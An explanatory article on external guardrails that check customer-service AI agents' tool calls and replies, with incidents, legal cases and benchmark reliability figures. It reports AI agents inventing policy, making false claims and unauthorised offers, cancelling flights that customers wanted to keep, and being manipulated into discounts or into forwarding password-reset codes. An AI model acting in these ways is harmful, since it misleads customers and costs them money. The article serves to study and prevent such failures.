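# Guardrails for customer-facing AI agents: checks that stop a mistake before it reaches the customer

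## What is a guardrail, and where does it sit around an agent?

A guardrail is a check outside the language model that examines a message or action the model proposes and can stop or change it before it takes effect. Companies want these checks because their language models now do more than answer questions. An airline's chat assistant, for example, may look up a booking, cancel it and refund the customer. An *agent* here is a language model that talks with a customer and can call software tools in a loop until it has settled the request. The *operator* is the company that provides the agent to its customers, and the *policy* is the operator's written rules on what the agent may say and do.

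Much of the research on safeguards for language models deals with abuse, such as users who try to extract dangerous content. But an agent can also break company policy when nobody means any harm. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes failures in which the user and the agent are both honest, but the agent doesn't follow the required procedure. For example, it issues a refund before verifying who is asking, or books a flight before the customer has agreed to it. A filter that looks for harmful content would miss these mistakes because the conversation contains no such content.

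### A cancellation the rules forbid

A customer wants to cancel an economy ticket 36 hours after booking it and did not buy travel insurance. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) lists this case among its examples of a policy violation. The rules come from the airline part of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests agents on simulated customers.

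Customers of this fictional airline can cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, or later if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, an economy or basic economy ticket needs travel insurance that covers the customer's reason for cancelling, even for gold members. Business tickets don't need insurance. The insurance costs 30 dollars per passenger, pays out for health or weather reasons, and can't be added after booking. The customer must explicitly confirm before any cancellation.

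Even though the policy is short, the original wording of that last rule leaves something to interpret. It requires a "yes" before any action that updates the booking database, but the list of such actions in brackets omits cancellation. Zwerdling and colleagues read the general rule as covering cancellation, which is surely what the airline would want.

Under the policy, the agent should refuse the customer with the 36-hour-old ticket because the airline has not cancelled the flight, the free period is over, and she has no insurance to invoke. The agent should not transfer her to a human employee either, since transfers are only for requests outside its scope.

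The cancellation tool, however, contains none of these eligibility rules, so if the model calls it for this booking, the tool cancels the booking. Yao and colleagues did build some restrictions into their tools. For example, a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile produces an error. For cancellations, they left the eligibility check to the model, and the policy includes a warning that the agent must make sure the rules apply before it calls the tool. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the benchmark, rewords the rules but keeps the warning.

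### One turn of the agent

An agent of this kind is an ordinary program that sends text to a language model and acts on the model's reply. The text begins with the *system prompt*, the operator's standing instructions, which the customer never sees. In the template that Barres and colleagues use, the system prompt has a few lines on how to behave, followed by the whole policy. The model also receives descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far.

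The model then produces either a message to the customer or a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. (The benchmark's policy forbids doing both at once.) A tool call is only text, so it has no effect until the program around the model reads it and runs the matching function. The program adds the function's output, the *tool result*, to the conversation and runs the model again on the longer text. Once the model produces a message instead, the program delivers it and waits for the customer to answer.

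Suppose the customer writes that she booked yesterday and would like to cancel. The policy requires a user ID and a reservation number, so the model asks for them. When she answers, the model produces a call to the lookup tool, and the program fetches the reservation. The record lists the cabin as "economy", insurance as "no", and the time of booking. The benchmark fixes the current time at 15:00 on 15 May 2024, so a booking made 36 hours earlier would be stamped 03:00 on 14 May.

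From here, a correct run ends with a polite refusal. In a faulty run, the model produces a cancellation call, the program executes it, and the model then writes a friendly note about a refund within 5 to 7 business days. The customer sees only the messages, not the agent's tool calls or their results, so nothing in the conversation would look wrong to her.

### Four points where software can intervene

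In this loop, the operator's program carries all text between the customer, the model and the booking system, and it can check each piece before passing it on. The four main places to check are the incoming message, the documents and tool results that enter the conversation, the proposed tool call, and the outgoing reply.

Commercial products have much the same layout. Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry platform lists four points (user input, tool call, tool response and output) and marks the two tool-related ones as previews. Some schemes have more points. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a design for single-agent and multi-agent systems, adds the moment when a tool is first registered. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification has eight points, including the agent's startup and shutdown, and a rule at each can allow, warn, deny or escalate. The four common points are enough to locate an honest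 mistake, and the airline case looks different at each.

The incoming message shows hardly any sign of a mistake. "I booked it yesterday" is true, since the booking dates from 14 May and it is now the 15th, but it wrongly suggests that the booking is less than a day old. A check at this point has only the customer's words, with no action to compare with the rules. It is better suited to catching requests that the agent should not handle at all. For example, the sample code in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives a customer-support agent an input check that blocks requests for help with maths homework.

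Wrong facts get in through the documents and tool results. If a customer has several reservations, the lookup may return the wrong one, which has insurance. An agent that searches a help centre may retrieve the paragraph on business tickets by mistake, or a page with last year's rules. The model's answer can then be wrong even if its reasoning is sound. Software could compare the reservation number in the record with the one the customer gave, or discard pages older than a certain date.

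The mistake first becomes a specific action when the agent proposes a tool call to cancel the reservation. The call looks the same whether the ticket is 18 or 36 hours old, so a check that reads only the call can't detect the mistake. The check has to fetch the booking time, the cabin, the insurance field and the status of the flights, and compare them with the rules. The agent could also make a different mistake here. Suppose the ticket is insured and the customer is ill, so she is entitled to cancel, but she has only asked whether she could. Cancelling now would satisfy every condition on the ticket but break the rule on confirmation. To catch this, a check has to read the conversation, because the booking record doesn't show whether she confirmed.

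An agent's reply can be wrong even when the agent hasn't called a tool. The model may incorrectly write that a customer can cancel free of charge, and she may make other plans as a result. A check on the cancellation tool wouldn't catch this error, because the check runs only when the tool is called. The reply can also be wrong after a tool call, for example if the booking system rejects a cancellation and the model writes that it succeeded.

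A filter for harmful content would help little at any of the four points. *AgentTrust* (2026), a design for checking tool calls, makes a related criticism of Llama Guard, a widely used family of classifiers that sort text into categories of harm. It says their output depends on the surrounding text, not on whether the action is irreversible. A courteous message about a refund passes such a filter. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, says more generally that agents with tools require checks on the arguments of the call, the state of the system and the downstream effects.

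### What makes a check a guardrail

Operators have several ways to keep an agent within the policy. A guardrail is the only one that runs outside the model, judges a specific proposed message or action, and acts before the message is sent or the action takes effect.

A guardrail is "outside the model" if a separate piece of software receives the proposed action, obtains a verdict on it, and carries out or withholds the action accordingly, whatever the agent's own model has concluded. Many guardrails meet this condition while using a language model themselves. In their main experiments, Kang and colleagues use the same model for the agent and the check. The check still counts as external because it is a separate call with its own instructions, and a negative verdict keeps the tool from running. Zwerdling and colleagues also tried showing the agent the policy again before each action and asking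 it to reconsider. This falls outside the definition because the agent could go ahead regardless.

An instruction in the system prompt fails the same condition. The agent needs it, and it can make the model behave better, but the same model that may misread "yesterday" is also the only thing applying the 24-hour rule. The benchmark's policy warns the agent to make sure the rules apply, but nothing else enforces that warning. Zwerdling and colleagues call relying on such instructions the "best-effort" strategy.

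Training makes mistakes rarer over many conversations, but it doesn't check an individual action, such as a cancellation, before it runs. Zwerdling and colleagues also doubt that tuning a model on approved answers carries over well from answering questions to changing bookings, where the right action depends on the current data and the whole conversation so far. *AgentTrust* presents its external check as a complement to training, one that requires no retraining and catches mistakes the trained model still makes.

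A check that judges a concrete proposal can't help when the agent proposes nothing. Zwerdling and colleagues name this as a limitation of their own system, which runs just before a tool call and so can't catch an agent that should have called a tool and didn't. If the customer had booked 18 hours ago and the agent wrongly refused to cancel, no cancellation call would reach the check. The error would appear only in the reply, so catching it would require a check on replies.

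A guardrail stops a mistake before it reaches the customer, whereas an audit looks for mistakes in finished conversations, such as a ticket the agent should not have cancelled. Zwerdling and colleagues concede that an audit is easier to build, since detecting an unauthorised refund is simpler than preventing one. An audit also gives the operator material for repairs, but the money may already be gone when it finds the error. *From Agent Traces to Trust* uses "guardrail" more broadly, to cover checks before, during and after execution, but it too separates the check that decides whether a tool call should proceed from later inspection for debugging, audit and recovery.

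A check can start on time and still finish too late to stop a mistake. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a page in the documentation of its toolkit for building agents, checks on the customer's input run in parallel with the agent by default. This reduces waiting time, but the agent may already have run tools by the time the check finds a problem. Developers can change a setting to make the check finish first. Checks on tools can run before the tool does and can skip the call. In the same toolkit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that writes the final answer. OpenAI advises developers who need to check every custom tool call to put the validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

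Many people use the word more loosely, to include instructions in the agent's prompt. Decagon, a company that sells customer-service agents, lists the system prompt as one place where guardrails exist in its glossary entry *AI guardrails*. It does distinguish "soft" guardrails in the prompt from "hard" ones, which typically need evaluation layers independent of the model. OpenAI's practical guide to building agents puts "guidelines and guardrails" under the agent's instructions. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026), a research paper that proposes separating a model's reasoning from the execution of its actions, lists prompt constraints as one type of guardrail, along with output filters and rule-based validation.

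When an operator asks a supplier whether there is a guardrail against late cancellations, "yes" can mean two different things. It may mean an instruction in the prompt, which is only as reliable as the model's reading of it in each conversation. Or it may mean a program that blocks late cancellation calls. The operator can test that program without the agent, by giving it a few hundred bookings of different ages and counting the wrong decisions.

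### Kinds of calls, checks and errors

Most of the danger comes from a minority of the tools. A *read-only* call looks something up without changing data. A *mutating* call changes something, such as a booking, a balance or a record. The airline agent in τ-bench has 13 tools, six of which are mutating. They book a reservation, cancel one, change its flights, passengers or baggage, and send the customer a certificate with a cash value. The other seven search for flights, fetch records, do calculations or transfer the customer to a human. Kang and colleagues check only calls to the six mutating tools, which keeps the cost down. However, a read-only call can still do harm by showing one customer another customer's details.

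The check can take two forms. A *code guard* is ordinary program code or formal logic that always gives the same result for the same input. It suits the 24-hour rule, where the program subtracts one time from another and compares the result with a limit. A *verifier* is a second call to a language model, which checks the agent's proposal against the policy. It suits the rule on confirmation, because customers express agreement in many ways and the check has to distinguish "fine, go ahead then" from a question like "so I could cancel?" However, the verifier can misread a conversation much as the agent did, because it is also a language model.

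Either form can make two kinds of error. In a *missed violation*, the check lets through a message or action that breaks the policy, such as cancelling the 36-hour-old ticket. In a *false block*, the check stops something the policy permits. For example, a guard that compared calendar dates instead of hours would block a customer who booked at nine last night and wants to cancel this morning. False blocks matter too, because a guard that blocked every cancellation would be useless even though it would never miss a violation. Zwerdling and colleagues remark that an unnecessary alert can do as much damage as a missing one.

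Sometimes a check can't determine whether an action is allowed, for example because the reservation system doesn't respond or the record arrives without its booking time. A *fail-closed* check then blocks the action, while a *fail-open* check lets it through. OpenAI recommends failing closed when a reviewer times out or becomes unavailable, but that advice is for cybersecurity work, where a wrong action can do far more harm than a wrongly cancelled ticket. If the airline's check failed closed, the agent would be unable to cancel tickets during an outage, even for customers entitled to a cancellation.

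## What happens when the customer is the first to find the mistake?

When no check stops a mistake, the customer often discovers it, sometimes only after spending money. The operator must then decide whether to honor what its software told them. Most public information about such disputes comes from press reports and customers' posts, but one case led to a written decision that records the evidence and both sides' arguments.

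### Air Canada's bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the immediate family. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, quotes part of the reply. The chatbot told customers who needed to travel immediately, or had already travelled, to apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

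The answer was wrong, and the words "bereavement fares" in it linked to a page on the same website that ruled out requests after travel. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for C$845.38. An employee had estimated the bereavement fare at about C$380 each way by phone, but there is no evidence that the two discussed applying after travel. Moffatt applied on 17 November and was still writing to the airline in February 2023. An Air Canada representative then admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The two sides still couldn't agree on a refund.

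Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is his, although press reports often attribute it to the airline. In his view, the chatbot was just a part of the website, and Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website.

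Rivers treated the case as *negligent misrepresentation*, in which a company makes a misleading statement because it didn't take reasonable care. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading and made negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. The airline owed a duty of care because it was a service provider and Moffatt was its customer. On the question of care, Air Canada mainly argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site. Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another, or why they should trust the bereavement page more than the chatbot. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

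The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages are the difference between what Moffatt paid and what bereavement tickets would have cost with taxes and charges. Rivers awarded them as compensation for a loss and did not rule that the chatbot's answer had become part of the contract.

A small-claims ruling like this doesn't bind higher courts, and it is not controlling precedent in the United States, according to an analysis on Mondaq, a legal commentary site. The airline also argued its case poorly. It relied on terms in its tariff without submitting the relevant part, and it offered no figure of its own for the bereavement fare. A better-prepared company might have done better on the same facts.

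Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the answer may have come from a fixed script rather than a language model. If so, someone could have found the error by comparing the script with the policy page before publication. If a model wrote the answer, a check could have compared the outgoing reply with the page it linked to.

### Cursor's one-device rule

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by Anysphere, were logged out whenever they switched devices. One of them wrote to customer support. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that the emailed reply, signed "Sam", called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. eWeek quotes the email as describing "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Sam was an AI bot, and Anysphere had no such policy.

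The story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions, though the reports don't give a number. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised and confirmed that customers could use Cursor on several machines. He also said that the developer who raised the issue had received a refund and that the company now labelled AI replies to support emails, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes The Register.

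The logouts turned out to come from a bug that created unwanted sessions on slow connections. Customers who wrote in were reporting that bug, but the bot told them it was intentional, citing a rule it had invented. A company that relies on support emails to learn about bugs could miss such reports without noticing.

This error is harder to catch than Air Canada's. The bereavement answer contradicted a published page, but an invented rule may contradict nothing if the operator has never written about the subject. A check that looks only for contradictions would let the email through. To catch it, a check would have to look for a passage in the operator's documents that supports each claim about policy, and hold back the reply if any claim has no support. The new label tells customers that a reply came from AI, but it wouldn't stop another invented rule.

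### Bunnings and Woolworths

A customer in Queensland asked the AI assistant of Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, how to replace the plug on an extension cord. The assistant replied with six steps, according to Internet Retailing's *Bunnings addresses ‘illegal advice’ from its AI chatbot*, which mentions no injury. Only a licensed electrician may legally do this work in Queensland. The Queensland Government's *Don’t do your own electrical work* and Bunnings Workshop, the chain's own advice site, both give it as an example of electrical work.

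Bunnings said it had strengthened its safeguards so that the assistant would refer questions about electrical, plumbing or other licensed work to a qualified tradesperson. It also put a notice above the chat box. Checking the incoming message makes sense here because the question alone shows that the subject is off limits. But a crude check would also turn away a customer who only wants to know which extension cord to buy.

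A check on the reply could also have stopped the mistake. According to the assistant's terms of use, its do-it-yourself guidance comes from the Bunnings website and Bunnings Workshop. If the list of licensed work was already online, software could have compared the six steps with it before the customer saw them.

RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026) describes a call to Olive, the assistant used by the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths. Olive asked for the caller's date of birth and, after getting it, rambled about its mother. Woolworths told reporters that the lines were deliberately scripted and would stop, according to The Sizzle, though many people had assumed a language model was making things up. A guardrail that compares replies with approved material wouldn't catch such lines, because the operator had approved them.

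The errors about prices matter more. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) reports that testing found wrong prices for basic items. When its author asked about one product, Olive checked the stock but gave no clear price. The same article, which The New Daily (2026) also published, explains that a language model has no access to current prices unless the operator connects it to a live database, and that a weak connection can lead to outdated prices. Ordinary code could compare any price in a reply with that database before the reply is sent. This check would miss the unclear answer, which has no price to compare. None of these reports identifies a customer who lost money.

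### Five kinds of mistake

Air Canada's chatbot, Cursor's bot and Olive all produced false statements about the operator's rules or prices. The Bunnings case is less clear, because the six steps may have been technically accurate but implied that customers could do the work themselves. Agents failed in other ways in 2026, and each kind of failure requires a check with different information.

An *unauthorised promise* commits the operator to something the agent had no permission to offer. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, describes a chatbot at BMW Toronto, a car dealer, that offered a customer $27,162.79 for a car. The dealer withdrew the offer, then honoured it after the broadcaster CBC called. Comparing the message with published policy might not catch this mistake, because the figure is an offer, not a claim about a rule. The check needs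 a limit on how much the agent may offer, and it can send any higher offer to an employee.

A less reliable story comes from an anonymous UK shop owner's Reddit post, which nobody has verified. Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* retells the post, in which a customer talked the shop's chatbot into a 25% discount, bargained it up to 80%, and placed an order worth more than £8,000. When the owner tried to cancel the order, the customer threatened to sue. This was not an innocent enquiry, but a fixed cap on discounts would have stopped the offer however the customer phrased the requests.

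A *forbidden action* is a change that the policy or the customer did not allow the agent to make. In August 2026, a Delta Air Lines customer wanted to cancel her flight from New York to Los Angeles and keep her flight home. View from the Wing's *Delta's AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe*, a travel blog article, reports that the airline's AI assistant confirmed this. But the refund receipt she posted lists both flights and shows that Delta returned all 32,400 of her frequent-flyer miles. According to her, customer service said it couldn't help and expected her to pay almost twice as much for a one-way ticket home.

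According to the blog, a return trip can be a single ticket with two parts, so removing one flight may mean reissuing the ticket. A request to drop one flight seems to have become a cancellation of everything somewhere between the assistant and the booking system. This is informed guesswork, and the article includes no response from Delta.

Two checks could have helped. Before the cancellation, software could have compared the flights the call would cancel with the flight the customer named. Afterwards, a check on the reply could have looked up the booking and found that the return flight was gone. That would have been too late to save the ticket, but the customer would have learned about the cancellation immediately. The blog also suggests quoting the price of the changed trip and getting the customer's agreement before refunding anything.

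The blog also gives several examples of human airline staff cancelling the wrong flights. Its author argues that a defective automated process can damage thousands of reservations in the same way, while a bad employee damages one at a time. In June, Delta was planning to extend the assistant from 5% of app users to all of them in July. The airline also plans to use a service called Greenlight for rebooking. Goldstuck, in *AWS re:Invent*, describes Greenlight as a way for businesses to set rules that AI agents cannot break.

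In a *disclosure to the wrong person*, the information may be accurate and the action routine, but the recipient has no right to it. Meta's AI support tool gave attackers access to other people's Instagram accounts, and Social Media Today's *Instagram hack impacted more than 20K users* reports that Meta notified 20,225 users whose accounts the attackers had targeted. SC Media's *Meta AI customer support tricked into forwarding password reset codes* attributes the failure to a lack of proper identity verification and reports that Meta has fixed it. An honest caller could also receive someone else's details in much the same way, for instance if two customers share a name. The check must use both the identity the system has verified and the account that the reply or tool call concerns, because the wording of the request doesn't establish either.

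An *omitted step* is something the agent should have done and didn't. Mondaq gives the example of a bank customer who writes "I dispute this transaction" and receives a polite, accurate reply, but the message never reaches the team that handles disputes. A check for false statements would find nothing wrong. To catch the omission, the software has to check whether each step the procedure requires has happened.

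Sometimes the operator never required the system to get the customer's agreement. Complex's *Racing to Your Gate?* reports that American Airlines' automated system moved passengers to later flights without asking them, because it predicted that they would miss their connections. One passenger was landing with an hour to spare when he found he had lost his place on his connecting flight. The system is not a conversational agent, and the airline seems to have designed it to act without asking. A guardrail can enforce a rule that passengers must agree first only if the airline adopts that rule.

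A single incident can involve more than one kind of mistake. Delta's assistant apparently took a forbidden action and made a false statement about it, and an agent that skips an identity check may then disclose information to the wrong person. An operator that tests only whether its agent's answers are true would therefore miss many of the mistakes that cost customers money.

### What a wrong answer can cost the operator

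A customer who has received a promise usually wants the company to keep it. Her lawyer might argue that the chatbot had *apparent authority*, meaning that the company led her to believe the chatbot could make that promise. The lawyer might also argue that the company *waived* a fee or condition, or that *estoppel* applies, which can stop a party from going back on a statement that someone else has relied on. The company will probably respond that the chatbot had no power to change the terms.

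That response may defeat a contract claim and still leave the company liable. According to Mondaq's analysis, a statement can mislead a customer even if it doesn't change any terms. Moffatt won because Air Canada had carelessly given out wrong information and he had lost money by relying on it. The tribunal didn't need to decide whether the chatbot could change the airline's fare rules.

The legal theory also affects how much the customer can recover. If the offer from BMW Toronto was binding, the customer could demand the full price. If it was only a misrepresentation, damages would depend on what the customer lost by relying on it, perhaps by turning down another buyer. A customer who had not acted on the offer might have no loss to claim. *Moffatt* therefore gives only limited support to the idea that a company must honour every offer its chatbot makes.

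The customer's reliance must also be reasonable. Mondaq contrasts a chatbot on a public page that gives office hours with one inside a customer's account that addresses her by name and states a payment deadline. She has much more reason to trust the second. A customer who bargained with a chatbot until it offered an 80% discount would find it harder to claim that he innocently believed the offer. Several people who replied to the shop owner advised him to cancel the order.

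Operators try to limit customers' reliance on the agent with disclaimers. Bunnings' terms say that its assistant's prices are not an offer or a quote, product information may be inaccurate, and customers use the output at their own risk. But the terms also say that the company can't exclude certain guarantees under the Australian Consumer Law. Mondaq treats a disclaimer as one fact among several. A general warning may count for little if the company puts the chatbot in its official app, invites important questions, and makes it hard to reach an employee.

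An agent that omits a step can create liability even if every sentence in the conversation is true. Under Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments, a customer's spoken or written notice of an error can oblige the bank to start a set procedure. Regulation Z, which covers billing errors on credit accounts, generally requires written notice, sent to an address the creditor designates, within 60 days of the first statement with the error. A chat message might therefore trigger the bank's duties under Regulation E but not Regulation Z. The bank could still have a problem under Regulation Z if its chatbot wrongly tells a customer that it has opened a dispute and she misses the deadline as a result.

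### Regulators and insurers

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, takes the view that companies can't avoid consumer law by blaming an algorithm, according to the trade publication Inside Retail. The publication reports that in its 2025 snapshot of the AI industry, the ACCC warned of enforcement action and significant penalties for misleading AI responses. A retailer could be exposed if its chatbot wrongly denies a shopper a refund or promises too much. Inside Retail also claims that retailers are bound by whatever their bots promise. But the ACCC's warning, as reported, is about misleading customers, which is a separate matter from making a binding contract with them.

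In June 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau identified three recurring risks of chatbots: inaccurate answers, failure to recognise disputes, and poor access to human help. According to Mondaq, the bureau said its publication created no new obligations. FINRA, which oversees US broker-dealers, covers hallucinations and agents in its 2026 oversight report. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that FINRA told firms to develop procedures for agents that may act beyond what the user intended.

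Insurers have begun to sell cover for some of these losses. PYMNTS reports that Lloyd's of London launched a product in May 2025 through a startup called Armilla. It covers court claims against a business when an underperforming AI product harms a customer or another third party. PYMNTS concludes that courts, regulators and insurers now agree that a company owns what its model tells customers, but the only court case it cites is *Moffatt*, a small-claims ruling. Cover for court claims would leave out much of the damage in these incidents. For example, Cursor lost subscriptions without any reported lawsuit, and the Toronto dealer paid after a journalist called.

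## Why assume the model will be wrong instead of only improving it?

Whether a better model would make outside checks unnecessary depends on how often the best agents still get requests wrong, and on whether those mistakes are random or concentrated in certain kinds of request. The most widely used figures on both come from τ-bench and its successors.

### How τ-bench tests an agent

Yao and colleagues built two simulated businesses: an online shop, with 115 test tasks, and the airline from the cancellation example, with 50. In each task, the agent talks to a simulated customer, played by another language model following a short script that the agent never sees. In one script, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or only the exchanges, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but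 wants to hear both amounts. The script also describes her as in debt, sad and "very brief".

Davis's wording changes from run to run, but the script allows only one correct outcome under the shop's policy, so a program can grade each run. When the conversation ends, the program compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. It also searches the agent's messages for the required facts. For Davis, the agent must return the bottle, change nothing else, and mention the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The run scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise.

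This method misses some violations. If the agent returns the bottle without asking Davis to confirm, the database still looks right and the run passes, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. Tasks that call for a refusal are even easier to pass by accident. OpenRouter, a company that routes customers' requests to many different models, publishes continuously updated results from its own runs of the airline test in *τ²-Bench: Airline* (2026). It points out that an agent that turned everyone away would pass every task whose correct outcome is an unchanged database.

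For τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues added a telecom company whose customers have to do part of the work. If a phone has no data connection because it is in airplane mode, the agent must get the customer to turn airplane mode off. The simulated customer has 30 tools for inspecting and changing her phone. When the agent could operate the phone itself, GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points higher and o4-mini's was 25 points higher. Much of the difficulty therefore came from guiding another person, and a guardrail on the agent's own tool calls wouldn't catch bad instructions to a customer.

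The simulated customers make mistakes too, and these cause some of an agent's failures in this test. Barres and colleagues had people read 100 airline conversations, and in 13% they found a customer error serious enough to prevent the agent from completing the task.

### The same task four times

An average score doesn't tell an operator whether the agent handles the same request correctly every time. Researchers who test code generation often report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That makes sense for a programmer who can test several versions and keep one that works, but an airline can't cancel a customer's ticket four times and keep the best result. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced *pass^k*, pronounced "pass hat k", the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If the agent completes a task in c of n runs, the estimate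 for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For an agent that succeeds in three runs out of four, pass^1 is 3/4, pass^2 is 3/6, and pass^4 is 0.

In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) ran GPT 5.4 without a guardrail four times on each of the 50 airline tasks. It succeeded in 128 of the 200 runs (a pass^1 of 0.640) and completed 23 of the 50 tasks all four times (a pass^4 of 0.460).

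If every run of every task had the same independent 64% chance of success, the chance of four successes in a row would be 0.64^4, or about 0.17. The agent would then complete only about eight tasks all four times. The real figure is almost three times as high because all 72 failed runs came from 27 tasks, on which the agent succeeded only a third of the time. The failures cluster because some tasks are much harder for this agent than others, not because one run influences the next.

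The 2024 results show the same pattern. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks in an average attempt, and just under 25% of them in all eight attempts. If every task had the same chance of success and the attempts were independent, it would have completed about 2% of them in all eight.

Because failures cluster on certain requests, an operator can find the difficult ones by running each test several times, then concentrate checks there. But clustering also makes retrying less useful than the average suggests, because an agent that has failed on a request once will probably fail on it again.

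Some of the hard tasks may be faulty. On a public leaderboard, Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline test lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks. Some of their answer keys require the agent to cancel flights that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel, according to Princeton's page for the other 26 tasks. An agent that follows the policy would fail such a task every time, which looks just like clustering. Without the faulty tasks, the best accuracy on the leaderboard rises from 58.8% to 83.1%, but the best overall consistency score rises only from 0.79 to 0.82.

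Kang and colleagues used the later τ²-bench version of the tasks, which also had errors. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, which announces a further version, mentions corrections to wrong expected actions and ambiguous tasks. Outside auditors found many of these problems. The 27 tasks that GPT 5.4 failed at least once may therefore include some that no agent could reliably pass.

### Scores in late 2026

In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o did best on the airline tasks, completing 35.2% of them. On 20 November 2026, GPT-5.1 led OpenRouter's table with 80.0%. The best model's failure rate has therefore fallen from about two in three to one in five. The comparison is rough, because others have corrected tasks since 2024 and OpenRouter uses a different model to play the customer. The order at the top also means little, because the first 30 entries are within about four points of each other and a single model's score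 often varies by about two points between runs.

Sierra reports that text agents that reason before answering score about 85% on the benchmark it develops. Sierra also sells customer-service agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

One of OpenRouter's examples is close to the case of the 36-hour-old ticket. A customer asked to cancel a basic economy booking that was more than 24 hours old and had no insurance. The agent, running on the small model GPT-4o mini, looked up the booking, cancelled it and promised a $208 refund. In another run of the same task, the model cited the 24-hour rule and refused. An operator that had tested this request only once might have seen just the refusal.

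Agents do much worse at more complicated work. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* describes a simulated bank whose 698 documents contain both product details and internal procedures. The average task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls. In March 2026, the best model was GPT-5.2, with a pass^1 of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3%. Even when Sierra gave agents the relevant documents, the best pass^1 was about 40%. GPT-5.5 later reached a pass^1 of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6% while doing its own searches. Its pass^4 would be about 2% if it had the same chance of success on every task and each attempt were independent, so its failures cluster on particular tasks even more than those on the airline tasks. A more recent listing by Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, ranks Qwen3.8 Max first, at 51.3%.

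*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that reasoning models are generally more reliable than other models, but their reliability has improved more slowly than their accuracy. Larger models were usually better at judging their own chance of success but were often less consistent. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but vary the order. In customer service, the order can determine whether an action is allowed. For example, an agent that issues a refund before verifying who asked for it has broken the rule, even though it took both of the right steps.

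### From percentages to customers

A benchmark's failure rate doesn't predict how often an agent will break the rules with real customers. Researchers write the tasks to be difficult, and a run can fail for reasons unrelated to policy, such as an arithmetic error. The following calculation therefore starts from an assumed rate.

Suppose an agent breaks the policy in 1% of conversations. In 100,000 conversations, that makes 1,000 violations. A check that catches 90% of them leaves 100. If a second check catches 80% of violations, and its misses are independent of the first check's misses, 20 remain. In general, the number left is

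N × p × (1 − a) × (1 − b),

where N is the number of conversations, p is the violation rate, a is the share that the first check catches, and b is the share that the second catches among the violations the first has missed.

The definition of b matters because if the second check catches only 30% of what the first missed, 70 violations remain instead of 20. Testing the second check by itself won't reveal this, because it can catch 800 of the original 1,000 violations in both cases. If the misses are independent, it catches 720 of the 900 violations that the first check caught and 80 of the 100 that it missed. If the misses overlap, those numbers could be 770 and 30. To find out which case applies, the operator has to run the second check on the violations that the first check missed.

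Two checks tend to miss the same violations when they share a source of error. Two verifiers built on the same model may both treat "so I could cancel?" as consent. A code guard and a verifier may both approve a forbidden refund, even if they share no technology, because both use last year's policy. A second check is likely to add more if it uses different evidence, such as the booking record when the first check reads only the conversation.

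The agent and its verifier could also share blind spots, especially if they run on the same model. In tests of POLICYGUARD, the system that preceded POLICYGUIDE, Kang and colleagues paired a GPT 5.4 agent with a GPT 5.4 verifier, and pass^4 on the airline tasks rose from 0.46 to 0.58. The verifier evidently didn't repeat all the agent's mistakes. It only had to judge one proposed action against a checklist and the policy, while the agent had to run the whole conversation. But the improvement doesn't show how many mistakes the two still shared.

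A better model reduces p, so its benefit multiplies with that of the checks. Halving the violation rate to 0.5% would leave 500 violations before any check and 50 after the first check, if that check still catches 90%. If the new model eliminates mainly the easy mistakes, the remaining ones may also be harder for the check to catch, which would leave more than 50.

### What a monitor can enforce

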